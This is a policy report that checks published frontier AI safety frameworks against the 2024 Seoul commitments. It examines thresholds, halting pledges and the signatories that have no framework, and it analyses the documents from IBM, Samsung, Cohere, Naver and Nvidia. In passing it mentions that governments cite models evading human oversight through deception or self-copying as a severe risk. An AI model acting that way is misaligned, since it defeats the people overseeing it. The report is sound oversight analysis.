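# Do published frontier AI safety frameworks contain what the Seoul commitments require?

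## What the Seoul commitments ask a safety framework to contain

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary pledges about how companies should manage severe risks from their most capable AI models. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, with sixteen companies signed up. Four more joined in February 2025. Every signatory promised to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on how it assesses and manages those risks, and eight numbered paragraphs list what the companies agreed to do. Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Verifying that a framework contains what the eight paragraphs ask for is harder than verifying that it exists, partly because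 only some of the paragraphs are fairly exact. For example, a company can satisfy paragraph VIII, on the involvement of outsiders, without involving any.

A footnote defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. This threshold rises whenever a better model appears. A signatory whose best model is well behind could argue that it makes no frontier AI and that most of the paragraphs don't yet apply to it, though it would still have promised to publish a framework.

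### Where the pledge came from

Safety frameworks are a little older than the Seoul commitments. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. A month later, just before the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, several companies released safety policies at the British technology secretary's request, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which the government published alongside those policies, describes nine practices that they might cover. One is "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance how its precautions will grow as its models become more capable.

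OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later in 2023, and Google DeepMind adopted its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, describes the Seoul pledge as drawing on these three frameworks. Companies that signed without a framework were therefore agreeing to something close to what these three developers already did.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) describes these frameworks as risk management policies for keeping the potential dangers of frontier AI at an acceptable level. They are typically built from what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments: if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain protections in place before it goes further. The advantage is that the company sets these requirements before it has a finished model and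 a launch date to protect.

Nine of the first sixteen signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Signatories had until the next summit, in France, to publish their safety frameworks. On Friday 7 February 2025, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that the British government had that day added four companies to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024): the chipmaker Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. The Paris summit opened the following Monday, so these four had three days to publish.

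The official programme of the Paris summit had no slot for companies to report on their frameworks, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Participating organisations hurriedly arranged presentations in hotels around the city instead, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* The commitments don't name a body to receive or judge the frameworks, so their wording is the only common standard for assessing them.

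### The eight paragraphs as a checklist

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the full text. Paragraphs I to V concern risk management, VI concerns accountability, and VII and VIII concern transparency towards outsiders. The preamble also lists good practices, from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) to labels for AI-generated images. The checklist below omits these because the signatories affirm them separately and the preamble doesn't tie them to the framework.

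| Item | Paragraph | What the paragraph asks for | Wording that leaves room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | Risk assessment before deployment, and before and during training | "as appropriate", for training |
| 2 | I | Attention to internal and external test results | "as appropriate" |
| 3 | II | Thresholds for intolerable risk | |
| 4 | II | Monitoring of how near a model is to a threshold | |
| 5 | II | Input from trusted actors on the thresholds | "as appropriate", for home governments |
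| 6 | II | Consistency with international agreements | "relevant" |
| 7 | II | An explanation of how the company chose the thresholds | |
| 8 | II | Specific examples of intolerable situations | |
| 9 | II, footnote | Thresholds whose breach it is possible to assess | |
| 10 | III | How the company will find and apply mitigations, including security | |
| 11 | IV | An explicit process for a model that reaches a threshold | "if they assess" |
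| 12 | IV | The halting commitment | "in the extreme" |
| 13 | V | Checks that mitigations remain adequate | "as needed" |
| 14 | VI | Internal governance, with roles and resources | "sufficient" |
| 15 | VII | Public transparency on implementation, with more detail for trusted actors | exceptions for risk and trade secrets; "as appropriate" |
| 16 | VIII | An explanation of how outsiders take part | "if at all" |

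The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs: twice in I, once in II and once in VII. It does not appear in III and IV, which cover mitigations and what happens at a threshold, so companies have the least excuse for omitting those topics. The wording also differs in strength, since companies "will" set out thresholds but "should" include an explanation and examples. Because this is a voluntary pledge and not a law, it seems fairer to treat the "should" items as real requests and count their absence as a gap, though a smaller one than having no thresholds.

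### Thresholds

Paragraph II of the commitments defines a threshold as the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". A company may therefore release a model that has reached a threshold if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* quotes a stricter description from the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. At the close of the summit, she described the companies' task as setting thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models.

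The footnote to paragraph II lets companies define thresholds by model capabilities, estimated risk, the safeguards in place, the deployment setting, or other factors. Most have chosen capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, calls capability a proxy for risk and accepts capability thresholds as current best practice.

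The proxy fits awkwardly with paragraph IV, which allows a company to proceed only if residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigations, would stay below the threshold. This rule is clear when the threshold is an amount of risk. But safeguards usually make a model's capabilities harder to misuse without reducing them, so the model stays above a capability threshold even as its risk falls. A framework that sets only capability thresholds therefore specifies when the company will act but not how much residual risk it will accept. The Forum's brief splits the rule in two. Above a capability threshold, the company needs effective safeguards for that capability, and above a risk threshold, it needs safeguards that bring the risk back below the threshold. The first rule then depends largely on what counts as "effective". The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025)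 lists the lack of clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk, and for linking capabilities to them, among the current limitations of frameworks.

The other requests in paragraph II are more modest, and several of them would cost a company only a few sentences.

To monitor how close a model is to breaching a threshold (item 4), a company needs more than a pass-or-fail test. Testing only for the dangerous ability itself reveals a breach after it has happened. A framework that meets this item would describe an earlier warning sign, or testing frequent enough to show that a model is approaching the threshold.

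Companies should set their thresholds with input from trusted actors (item 5). The phrase "as appropriate" qualifies only the inclusion of the home government, meaning the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, so outside input is expected even when that government isn't involved. The commitments don't define a trusted actor, which leaves the choice to the company, and they don't explicitly call for the company to name the people it consulted. The Forum's brief goes further in one respect by calling for companies to disclose how they received outside input, but it qualifies that disclosure with "as appropriate".

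The international agreements in item 6 are most likely the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies' pledge, 27 countries and the European Union committed to developing shared risk thresholds of their own and cited both treaties. They also gave two examples of model abilities that could pose severe risks: meaningfully helping non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance through deception or self-copying. Companies could have used these examples as a starting point for working out what paragraph II means by a specific example (item 8).

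Frameworks seem weakest at explaining how companies chose their thresholds (item 7). A company can describe its procedure ("we consulted experts and modelled threats") or give a reason for setting a threshold at one point rather than slightly higher or lower. Paragraph II asks how thresholds "were decided upon", which probably allows either answer, but readers can disagree intelligently only if they know the reason. Companies and governments had both promised to work on thresholds. Two years after Seoul, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares thresholds for cyber, biological and AI-research risks, finds that companies set them ad hoc and with limited justification, leaving a fragmented set of thresholds.

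### Mitigations and the halting commitment

A mitigation is any measure that lowers risk. Paragraph III gives two kinds: changing how the system behaves, for example by training it to refuse certain requests, and protecting unreleased model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The paragraph calls for companies to articulate *how* they will identify and implement mitigations, so they could describe a method without strictly having to list measures. The Forum's brief also calls for the measures a company plans to apply at each threshold, as far as it can describe them without weakening them.

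Paragraph IV sets out what happens when a model reaches a threshold. The company applies mitigations and assesses the remaining risk, and it continues work only if that risk would stay below the threshold. In the last resort, the signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the only use of the verb "commit" in the eight paragraphs, and it drew most of the praise. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and added that regulation would obviously have to accompany it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls the clause a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure.

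Paragraph IV's commitment "not to develop or deploy" is strong on paper, but the company itself judges whether residual risk is low enough. The paragraph doesn't require an outside opinion, and a company under pressure to launch has a strong incentive to find that it is. The commitment covers both development and deployment, which makes it broader than some later versions. The Forum's brief, which calls it a key requirement of the commitments, recommends that companies state that they will pause development *or* deployment to the public. A company could keep that promise by delaying a launch while continuing to train the model and use it in-house. METR counts halting deployment and halting development as two separate elements, which is better practice because a framework can easily have one without the other. Paragraph IV also makes no exception for the conduct of rivals, whereas some companies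 have since written clauses that let them relax their measures depending on what other developers do.

### Accountability, transparency and outsiders

Paragraphs V and VI are mostly about conduct, which a framework can show only in part. Companies are to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risk, and to adhere to everything in I to V. A framework can name the person or committee that decides whether a model has reached a threshold, give someone responsibility for reviewing the framework, and describe how the company will check that its safeguards still work. It cannot prove that the company has provided "sufficient resources" unless it includes a budget.

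Under paragraph VII, a company should be publicly transparent about how it implements the other commitments. It may withhold information that would itself increase risk, and commercial secrets whose release would do harm out of proportion to the benefit for society. The company itself judges whether the harm is disproportionate. It should still share what it withholds with trusted actors, including its home government, "as appropriate".

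Under paragraph VIII, companies are to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments, academics, civil society and the public are involved in assessing a model's risks, the adequacy of the framework, and the company's adherence to it. A company that wrote "we involve no external parties in any of these" would comply in full. Readers tend to miss this. Wilhelm (2025), in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, summarises the paragraph as saying that external actors should be engaged in all three, which is a better rule than the one the companies signed. But a framework must still address each matter, so one that describes outside testing of models and never mentions whether anyone outside checks the company's adherence omits part of the required explanation.

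### Does the list bind the document or the company?

One could object to checking frameworks against this list, because the commitments set out what organisations will do (paragraphs I to VIII) and never state that a safety framework must contain these sixteen items. A company might set its thresholds in an internal memo, tell its government about them, and claim to have done what it promised.

The preamble to the Seoul commitments suggests that the required elements should appear in the published framework itself. Signatories undertake to develop AI responsibly in line with the commitments and to "demonstrate how they have achieved this by publishing a safety framework". If companies are to demonstrate this through the framework, a company that leaves out an element has not demonstrated it. The British government read the commitments this way when it announced them, saying that the frameworks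 would outline when severe risks become intolerable and what companies would do to stay within their thresholds. The most important paragraphs also ask companies to set out thresholds, articulate how they will choose mitigations, and set out explicit processes, all of which are difficult to do in private.

The case for requiring content in the framework itself is weaker for the later paragraphs. Paragraph VIII refers to the safety framework "as described under I-VI", which suggests that a framework covers the first six paragraphs and that VII and VIII are separate duties. A company could report on implementation in the documents it issues with each new model. In its brief, the Forum interprets VIII as calling for an explanation within the framework, but also allows that other governance materials may cover internal compliance. It is reasonable to expect II, III and IV in the framework, with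 no substitutes, and to look there first for I, V and VI. For VII and VIII, another public document should count if the framework refers to it.

The preamble also allows the organisations' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to evolve because the state of the science is evolving. They will then publish updates that include their reasons. This could be a loophole or a sensible provision for a young science, depending on how companies use it. OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, said the company was particularly glad to endorse the emphasis on refining approaches. On a narrow reading, a company may change how it meets a paragraph, for example by replacing one threshold with a better one. On a broad reading, it may drop any commitment in paragraphs I to VIII, including the one on halting, if it publicly explains why. The wording supports the broad reading somewhat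 better. Even on that reading, the three outcomes stay fixed, among them that companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks". A change without published reasons is a breach on either reading.

### How others have read the required content

Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson (2025) wrote *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* for the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that studies and tests advanced models, so theirs is the reading closest to an official one. The paper is dated 5 February 2025, five days before the Paris summit. It starts from the Seoul promise to publish a framework and divides the content into three areas: risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. Paragraphs I and II of the commitments fit the first area, III and most of IV the second, and V to VIII largely the third. For each area, the paper collects emerging practices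 from companies, governments and researchers. It presents them as an overview and a starting point for discussion, because frameworks are new and changing quickly. These practices can help a company draft its first framework, but a practice that some companies follow is not the same as an item that all twenty promised, and the paper does not test compliance.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* uses nearly the same scheme but separates identification from assessment, which makes four components. The Forum's brief has five because it gives thresholds their own heading. These differences matter little. METR's list of nine common elements departs further from the Seoul text because METR compiled it from what the published policies share. It includes testing that brings out a model's full abilities, which the eight paragraphs never mention, but has no separate entry for the explanation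 of thresholds or for input from trusted actors. A framework could therefore score well on METR's list and still lack items 5 and 7.

### Present, matching, checkable

The Seoul commitments include no scale for grading a framework, and checking only whether each element appears would give vague documents too much credit. This report therefore uses three standards of its own. An element is *present* if the framework mentions it, *matching* if its text meets the requirement in the Seoul paragraph, and *checkable* if an outsider could tell whether the company had kept to it.

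A hypothetical framework might say, "If one of our models could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon, we will treat the risk as intolerable unless strong safeguards are in place." This sentence contains a threshold and matches the core of paragraph II (item 3), since it gives a point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless mitigated. A generous reader could also count it as a specific example (item 8). It does not address monitoring, outside input or the reasons for choosing the threshold, which the framework would have to cover elsewhere.

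A threshold based on whether a model gives a novice significant help cannot be checked if it doesn't say how much help is significant, what the help is compared with, or whether a biology undergraduate counts as a novice. Two honest people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold, and the company could choose the more convenient reading. To make the threshold checkable, the company would have to name a test, such as a trial in which people without training in biology attempt the planning steps with either the model or an ordinary search engine. It would also have to state what gap between the two groups counts as significant and promise to publish the result before release.

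This third standard goes somewhat beyond what the signatories agreed to. The footnote to paragraph II requires that it be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, but it doesn't specify who must be able to do so, and a company that can assess its own thresholds has arguably met the requirement. A commitment to halt is even harder to check, because outsiders rarely know what a company is training and can't distinguish a model it quietly abandoned from one that never existed. A checkable threshold also isn't necessarily strict, since a company could set the gap in the trial at a hundredfold, publish every result, and never come near the threshold.

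## Signatories that published no framework or a different kind of document

Those three standards apply only to companies that have published a framework. In December 2025, eight of the twenty signatories had published either nothing or a document that METR didn't count as a framework.

### The record at four dates

There is no clear count of missing frameworks as of the deadline, 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, reviewed the original sixteen signatories nine days later and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge. Those ten included Meta, which had published a framework, and xAI, which had published a draft, so the figure is not a count of missing frameworks.

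METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, had twelve entries in December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Ten of these belong to the original sixteen signatories. Because xAI had only a draft in February 2025, a rough estimate from this later list is that at most nine of the sixteen had a finished framework when the Paris summit opened that month. This assumes that nobody published one and then withdrew it.

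METR's index listed six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). It mentioned IBM and Samsung separately. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the same month, also assessed twelve frameworks, but the two teams may have worked from the same list.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades nine AI companies on their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Only two of METR's six, Z.ai and Mistral, are among the nine, and the index records both as having signed the Seoul commitments without publishing a framework. METR's survey of common elements still gave the total as twelve in November 2026, but the text was the December 2025 version, so it adds no newer information.

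| Signatory | What it had published | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | No framework | Future of Life Institute, June 2026 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | No framework | Future of Life Institute, June 2026 |
| 01.AI | No framework | METR, December 2025 |
| Inflection AI | No framework | METR, December 2025 |
| MiniMax | No framework | METR, December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | No framework | METR, December 2025 |
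| IBM | A summary of its governance practices | METR, December 2025 |
| Samsung | A framework for on-device AI | METR, December 2025 |

Most of these entries are a year old, and any of the six signatories could have published a framework since, including Mistral and Z.ai after early June. The count of six without a framework is therefore as of December 2025 and may be too high now.

The Future of Life Institute's index entry for Z.ai has also changed. The late 2025 edition recorded the company's framework as published, with implementation in progress. METR listed no framework for Z.ai at about the same time, and neither does the institute's 2026 edition. Z.ai could have withdrawn a framework between the two editions, but it seems more likely that the institute had relied on the company's own account or counted a different document as a framework.

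### IBM and Samsung

IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) appeared on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. Its subtitle calls it an "AI Safety and Governance Framework", and IBM presents it as aligned with the core objectives of the Seoul commitments. The short newsroom post describes things IBM already had, such as its ethics principles, its data management programme and a guide to the responsible use of its Granite models. The guide has four steps, from preparing data to collecting feedback after release. Much of the rest of the post lists open-source projects and partnerships.

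Samsung's five-page *AI Safety Framework*, which covers AI that runs on consumer electronics, is more specific than IBM's. Samsung tests each model on public benchmarks for problems such as toxicity, bias and untruthfulness, and a red team attacks the model in an isolated environment. Developers then consider fixes, such as retraining the model or deploying a safer one, and the evaluators plan another round of tests to see whether the fixes worked.

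On its *AI Ethics* web page, updated in June 2026, Samsung says the framework fulfills its commitments under the "Seoul AI Business Pledge". That is not the title of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but those commitments did call for signatories to announce a safety framework around the Paris summit.

Against the sixteen-item checklist, the two documents compare as follows.

| Items | IBM | Samsung |
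|---|---|---|
| 1–2: risk assessment and test results | Present: evaluation is one step in the Granite guide | Present, with some detail on methods; no outside results |
| 3–9: thresholds | Absent | Absent |
| 10: mitigations | Present: "guardrails" in general | Present: retraining, or choosing a safer model |
| 11–12: process at a threshold, and halting | Absent | Absent |
| 13: checks on mitigations | Present: "continuous feedback" | Present: tests after a fix |
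| 14: internal governance | Present: names structures but not who decides | Matching in part: gives one team responsibility |
| 15: public transparency | Present | Present |
| 16: role of outsiders | Present: scrutiny of open models by the community | Absent |

Nine of the sixteen items are missing from both documents, including everything on thresholds and halting. Samsung comes closer than IBM to meeting the commitments, because it describes a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting that resembles the process in paragraph IV. But Samsung doesn't say what test result would be unacceptable. It could have named, for example, the toxicity benchmark score at which it would refuse to release a model.

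The preamble to the Seoul commitments calls for a safety framework "focused on severe risks". The larger problem is that neither company's document mentions biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system. Samsung comes closest on its ethics page, which lists "dangerous information" as a risk alongside bias and leaks of personal data.

METR says it left out IBM because IBM summarised its existing governance without publishing a framework for managing severe risks. For Samsung, METR notes only that the framework concerns on-device AI. METR presumably left it out for the same reason, since a model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to be among the most capable in the world.

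Missing capability thresholds can't be why METR leaves IBM and Samsung out of its count, because it finds such thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks it counts. One of the other three is Cohere's, which concentrates on risks to business customers, including insecure code and discriminatory outputs. Some of these risks are close to the subjects Samsung's document covers. In a footnote to the same survey, METR describes the IBM and Samsung documents as "similar" to the twelve.

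The number of published frameworks therefore depends on the definition. The count is nine if a framework must have capability thresholds, twelve by METR's definition, and fourteen if any document that a company offered in response to the pledge qualifies. METR's definition seems the most useful because it includes frameworks that cover severe risks badly, whose missing thresholds can then be examined as faults, and excludes documents on other subjects, such as toxicity on phones, however careful they are. Cohere is a borderline case, and one could reasonably exclude it and count eleven.

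Drafts and late documents complicate the count further. The Seoul commitments set a deadline for publishing a safety framework but don't mention drafts. xAI's draft met the deadline on a literal reading, but a company can hardly show how it manages risk with a policy it hasn't adopted. In May 2025, Wiggers reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* that the company had then missed its own deadline for a final version. A final framework published late is easier to judge, because the company has missed the Seoul deadline but can still keep its other commitments.

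### "We build no frontier models"

Neither Mistral nor Z.ai appears to have publicly explained why it has no framework. The companies on METR's list could offer two defences, both worth considering even if nobody has made them formally.

One reading is that the pledge doesn't apply to a company without frontier models. The footnote on frontier AI gives this some support, but the full text in AGORA attaches a date to the promise to publish and no condition about capability.

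In paragraphs II and IV, companies also commit to planning before a model becomes dangerous, so having no dangerous model yet is a poor reason to have no plan. The signatories knew roughly how capable their models were when they signed. If this excuse were valid, a company could take credit for joining the pledge without promising anything.

A company in this position could meet the promise with little effort by stating that it builds no frontier models, describing the test results that would change its mind, and setting out what it would do then. METR has drafted an example, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. Joining late doesn't explain much either, since Nvidia and Magic signed up on the same day as MiniMax and 01.AI and are both among METR's twelve.

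Mistral would have the most trouble with this defence. In October 2026, it announced a preview of Mistral Large 4, its largest and most capable model, under the heading "Frontier performance". It described the model as well ahead of any American or European open-weight model (one whose weights the public can download) and as state of the art among open models for work that includes cybersecurity. Most of these comparisons are with other open models, but the Seoul definition refers to the most advanced models of any kind. Mistral could therefore still argue that the model falls short of the definition, although this would contradict the heading of its announcement.

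The missing framework is more serious because Mistral lets people download its models' weights. It said it would release the weights of Large 4 at the end of October, and Euronews reported the release on the 29th in *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). If a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, a company that offers it only through its own servers can tighten access. A company can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so it needs to settle any threshold for cyberattack capabilities before releasing them.

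Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told CNBC that the American debate over AI safety had been a cover for rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down, according to Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*. This complaint about competitors does not explain why Mistral published no framework. If Mensch thinks those competitors are negligent, publishing one would have been an obvious way to show that Mistral is different.

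### "We follow the rules at home"

The other defence is that a company already follows its own government's rules. This defence matters most for Z.ai, which the Future of Life Institute criticises for deferring entirely to government guidance.

China regulates these companies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* explains that rules in force since August 2023 require many providers of public-facing generative AI to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Providers must show, among other things, that their models uphold core socialist values and avoid discrimination. A voluntary national standard from 2025 covers 31 categories of risk, including content safety, commercial fairness and reliability. The paper concludes that these measures focus mainly on harmful content and security problems, and much less on catastrophic risk. A separate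 government framework does discuss weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it isn't binding.

A Chinese company could therefore follow every binding rule and still have no threshold for severe risk. The commitments also don't let a company substitute compliance with domestic law for a published framework. They mention home governments as sources of advice on thresholds, as possible evaluators, and as recipients of information too sensitive to publish. Zhipu signed nine months after the 2023 rules were issued, so it can't have been surprised by them.

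Z.ai has also joined a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, finds these strongly similar to the Seoul commitments, with comparable promises on red-teaming, transparency and organisational structures. In July 2025 the organisers added a promise to strengthen assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". This addition is closer to what the Seoul commitments require, but joining the domestic pledge does not fulfil them.

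A lack of concern or of examples seems unlikely to explain why Z.ai has not published a framework. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and was the only leader of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index to do so. The institute credits Z.ai with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and for limiting threats from models it uses internally, so the company may already have some of the content a framework needs. For the rest, it could borrow from the framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI released in July 2025 as a template for developers, which has "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks.

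Mistral has a similar defence under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which it signed. The code requires developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy. According to the text METR quotes, they need to publish only a summary, and only where managing the risks requires it. Mistral could therefore have a framework that satisfies the code but that the public has never seen. Sharing it with a regulator would fit the part of paragraph VII about trusted actors, but the Seoul signatories also promised to publish their frameworks.

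## Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA: frameworks without capability thresholds

METR found capability thresholds in all of the twelve frameworks except those published by Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. These three may still meet the Seoul commitments, because paragraph II also allows thresholds based on estimated risk, safeguards or deployment setting.

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) gives an example of a risk threshold: the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares such limits to those in aviation, where regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Both describe risk thresholds as hard to use because AI risk is hard to estimate reliably.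 *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) lists deployment context and a system's autonomy as further possible metrics, and adds that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold.

Whatever metric a framework uses, its threshold must mark the point where a severe risk becomes intolerable, and someone must be able to assess whether a model has reached it.

### Cohere's launch rule

Cohere's *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (2025) sorts the risks from a model's capabilities into malicious use, such as help with cybercrime, and harmful outputs in ordinary use, such as damaging inaccuracies. It then rates four example harms by their likelihood and severity in a business setting. It rates summaries of job applications that lead to discrimination as high on both, and insecure code as medium to high on both. The other two, malware and stories depicting child sexual abuse, are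 severe but unlikely in Cohere's view, because employers usually control what staff may do with company software.

These ratings combine likelihood with magnitude, as a risk threshold does, but they don't set a threshold because Cohere never says which combinations it would refuse to accept. Its test for launching a model, which it calls its "bright line", is that evaluations show "no significant regressions" compared with versions it has already launched.

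Cohere's launch rule separates acceptable models from unacceptable ones, and outsiders can check part of it because Cohere publishes results on benchmarks such as BOLD, a test of bias in generated text. But the rule tracks risk poorly. A new model could refuse harmful requests as often as its predecessor but write far better malware for anyone who gets past the refusals. Its refusal scores would show no regression even though the risk had risen. The rule also works only if the previous model was safe enough, and it would allow a long run of declines as long as each was too small to be "significant". Of the four harms Cohere rates, only malware comes close to the severe risks that the Seoul commitments address. Cohere therefore has no threshold of the kind paragraph II requires.

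Cohere deliberately left out thresholds for catastrophic risks, arguing that research on these risks lacks mature methods. It says studies of biological risk look at access to information but ignore the later steps and don't systematically compare models with the internet. This is a reasonable objection to false precision but a weaker one to having any threshold, because under paragraph II companies have to say what they would find intolerable, not how likely it is. Cohere could rule out releasing a model that guides a novice through making a pathogen without knowing whether it will ever build such a model. The evidence is also less thin than Cohere suggests. According to METR, Anthropic has run trials of how much a model helps novices, and OpenAI judged that versions of its deep research tool without safeguards were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

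### Naver's two frameworks

METR's findings on Naver, the South Korean internet company, concern its first framework, from June 2024. Naver (2024) addressed two risks there: loss of control, which it defined as AI severely disempowering the human species, and misuse, such as the development of biochemical weapons.

For loss of control, Naver aimed to evaluate its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold, with computing power as a possible indicator of that increase. This schedule helps with monitoring (item 4), but it does not specify what test result would be unacceptable.

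For misuse, Naver used a grid with a decision in each cell.

| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until further safety measures are in place |
| Special purpose, such as biochemical weapons | Open to authorised users only | Do not deploy |

Naver's "do not deploy" cell is the closest any of the three companies comes to a paragraph II threshold. It rules out deployment when the risk is severe, and it depends on the use and the need for safeguards, which fits the footnote. METR cites the text beneath the grid as a condition for halting deployment. But Naver never defined a "high" need for safeguards, so although the threshold matches paragraph II, readers can't check whether a system has reached it.

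The latest version, Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (July 2026), no longer contains this rule. It sorts services, not models, by their field, how widely people will use them, and their impact on life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination. For services in the highest-risk category, Naver promises an impact assessment before launch and safety evaluations afterwards, but no category rules out a launch. Naver will decide whether a service "meets our safety standards", but it doesn't publish the standards or explain what happens to a service that fails. The framework also no longer mentions loss of control, biochemical weapons or the three-month timetable.

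The difference is clearest for a general-purpose assistant that could help someone make a chemical weapon. Under the 2024 grid, Naver would have withheld the assistant until further measures were in place, and the text also said that Naver should deploy systems only if their safeguards had proven effective. Under the 2026 grid, the assistant is a general service with high impact. Naver establishes suitable safety measures for such services in advance, but no longer promises to wait until those measures have proven effective.

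The Seoul commitments require Naver to explain the change, and it gives three reasons: it now builds AI into many of its services, those services combine its own models with other companies' models, and South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The news outlet Edaily describes the change as a move away from a single standard centred on performance. Naver has good reasons to assess services as well as models, but none of them explains why it dropped the rule against deployment.

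Naver may still apply the rules in its 2024 framework. The new framework builds on the earlier misuse risks, and the cover of the 2024 document names the AI Safety Center as its manager. Naver created that center only in March 2026, so the cover was apparently updated after the document was first published. If both frameworks are in force, Naver should say so, because readers can't tell from the new one.

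### Nvidia's risk scores

Nvidia comes closer to a risk-based threshold. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) sets out a two-stage process. In the first stage, Nvidia scores a model from 1 to 5 on each of intended use, capabilities and autonomy. The highest of the three scores becomes the model's risk level, which determines who must approve it.

| Level | Features that lead to it | Oversight |
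|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Retail, education, text generation | Engineers document test results |
| 3 | Healthcare, transportation, molecule discovery | Engineers also document mitigations, with periodic review |
| 4 | Defence, biometric identification | A business unit leader approves a detailed assessment |
| 5 | A wide variety of undefined capabilities, or agents that act without user approval | An independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee, approves a detailed assessment |

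NVIDIA's framework puts a frontier model at level 5 whatever its purpose. But that rating only brings more scrutiny, and NVIDIA doesn't treat the risk at that level as intolerable.

The second stage scores each hazard with a formula:

Risk = likelihood × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Likelihood runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other four terms from 0.5 to 2, with higher values for worse hazards. The total therefore runs from 1 to 64.

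Simkin and colleagues illustrate this with disinformation. Applied to a frontier model, the whole process would run as follows:

1. The model's undefined range of capabilities puts it at level 5, so it needs a detailed assessment.
2. The assessors identify a hazard: a user could write prompts that make the model produce disinformation. They score it at 49.
3. Engineers add three controls. A filter on toxic prompts lowers the likelihood, limits on the rate of requests slow the onset, and a hidden watermark makes the output easier to detect.
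4. The assessors score the residual risk at 5.
5. The committee decides whether to approve the assessment.

The published scale can't produce a score of 49. The nearest possible score is 48, and for these three controls to reduce that to 5, the prompt filter alone would have to cut the likelihood from the highest grade to the lowest. NVIDIA presents the example as a template, so the numbers are probably illustrative.

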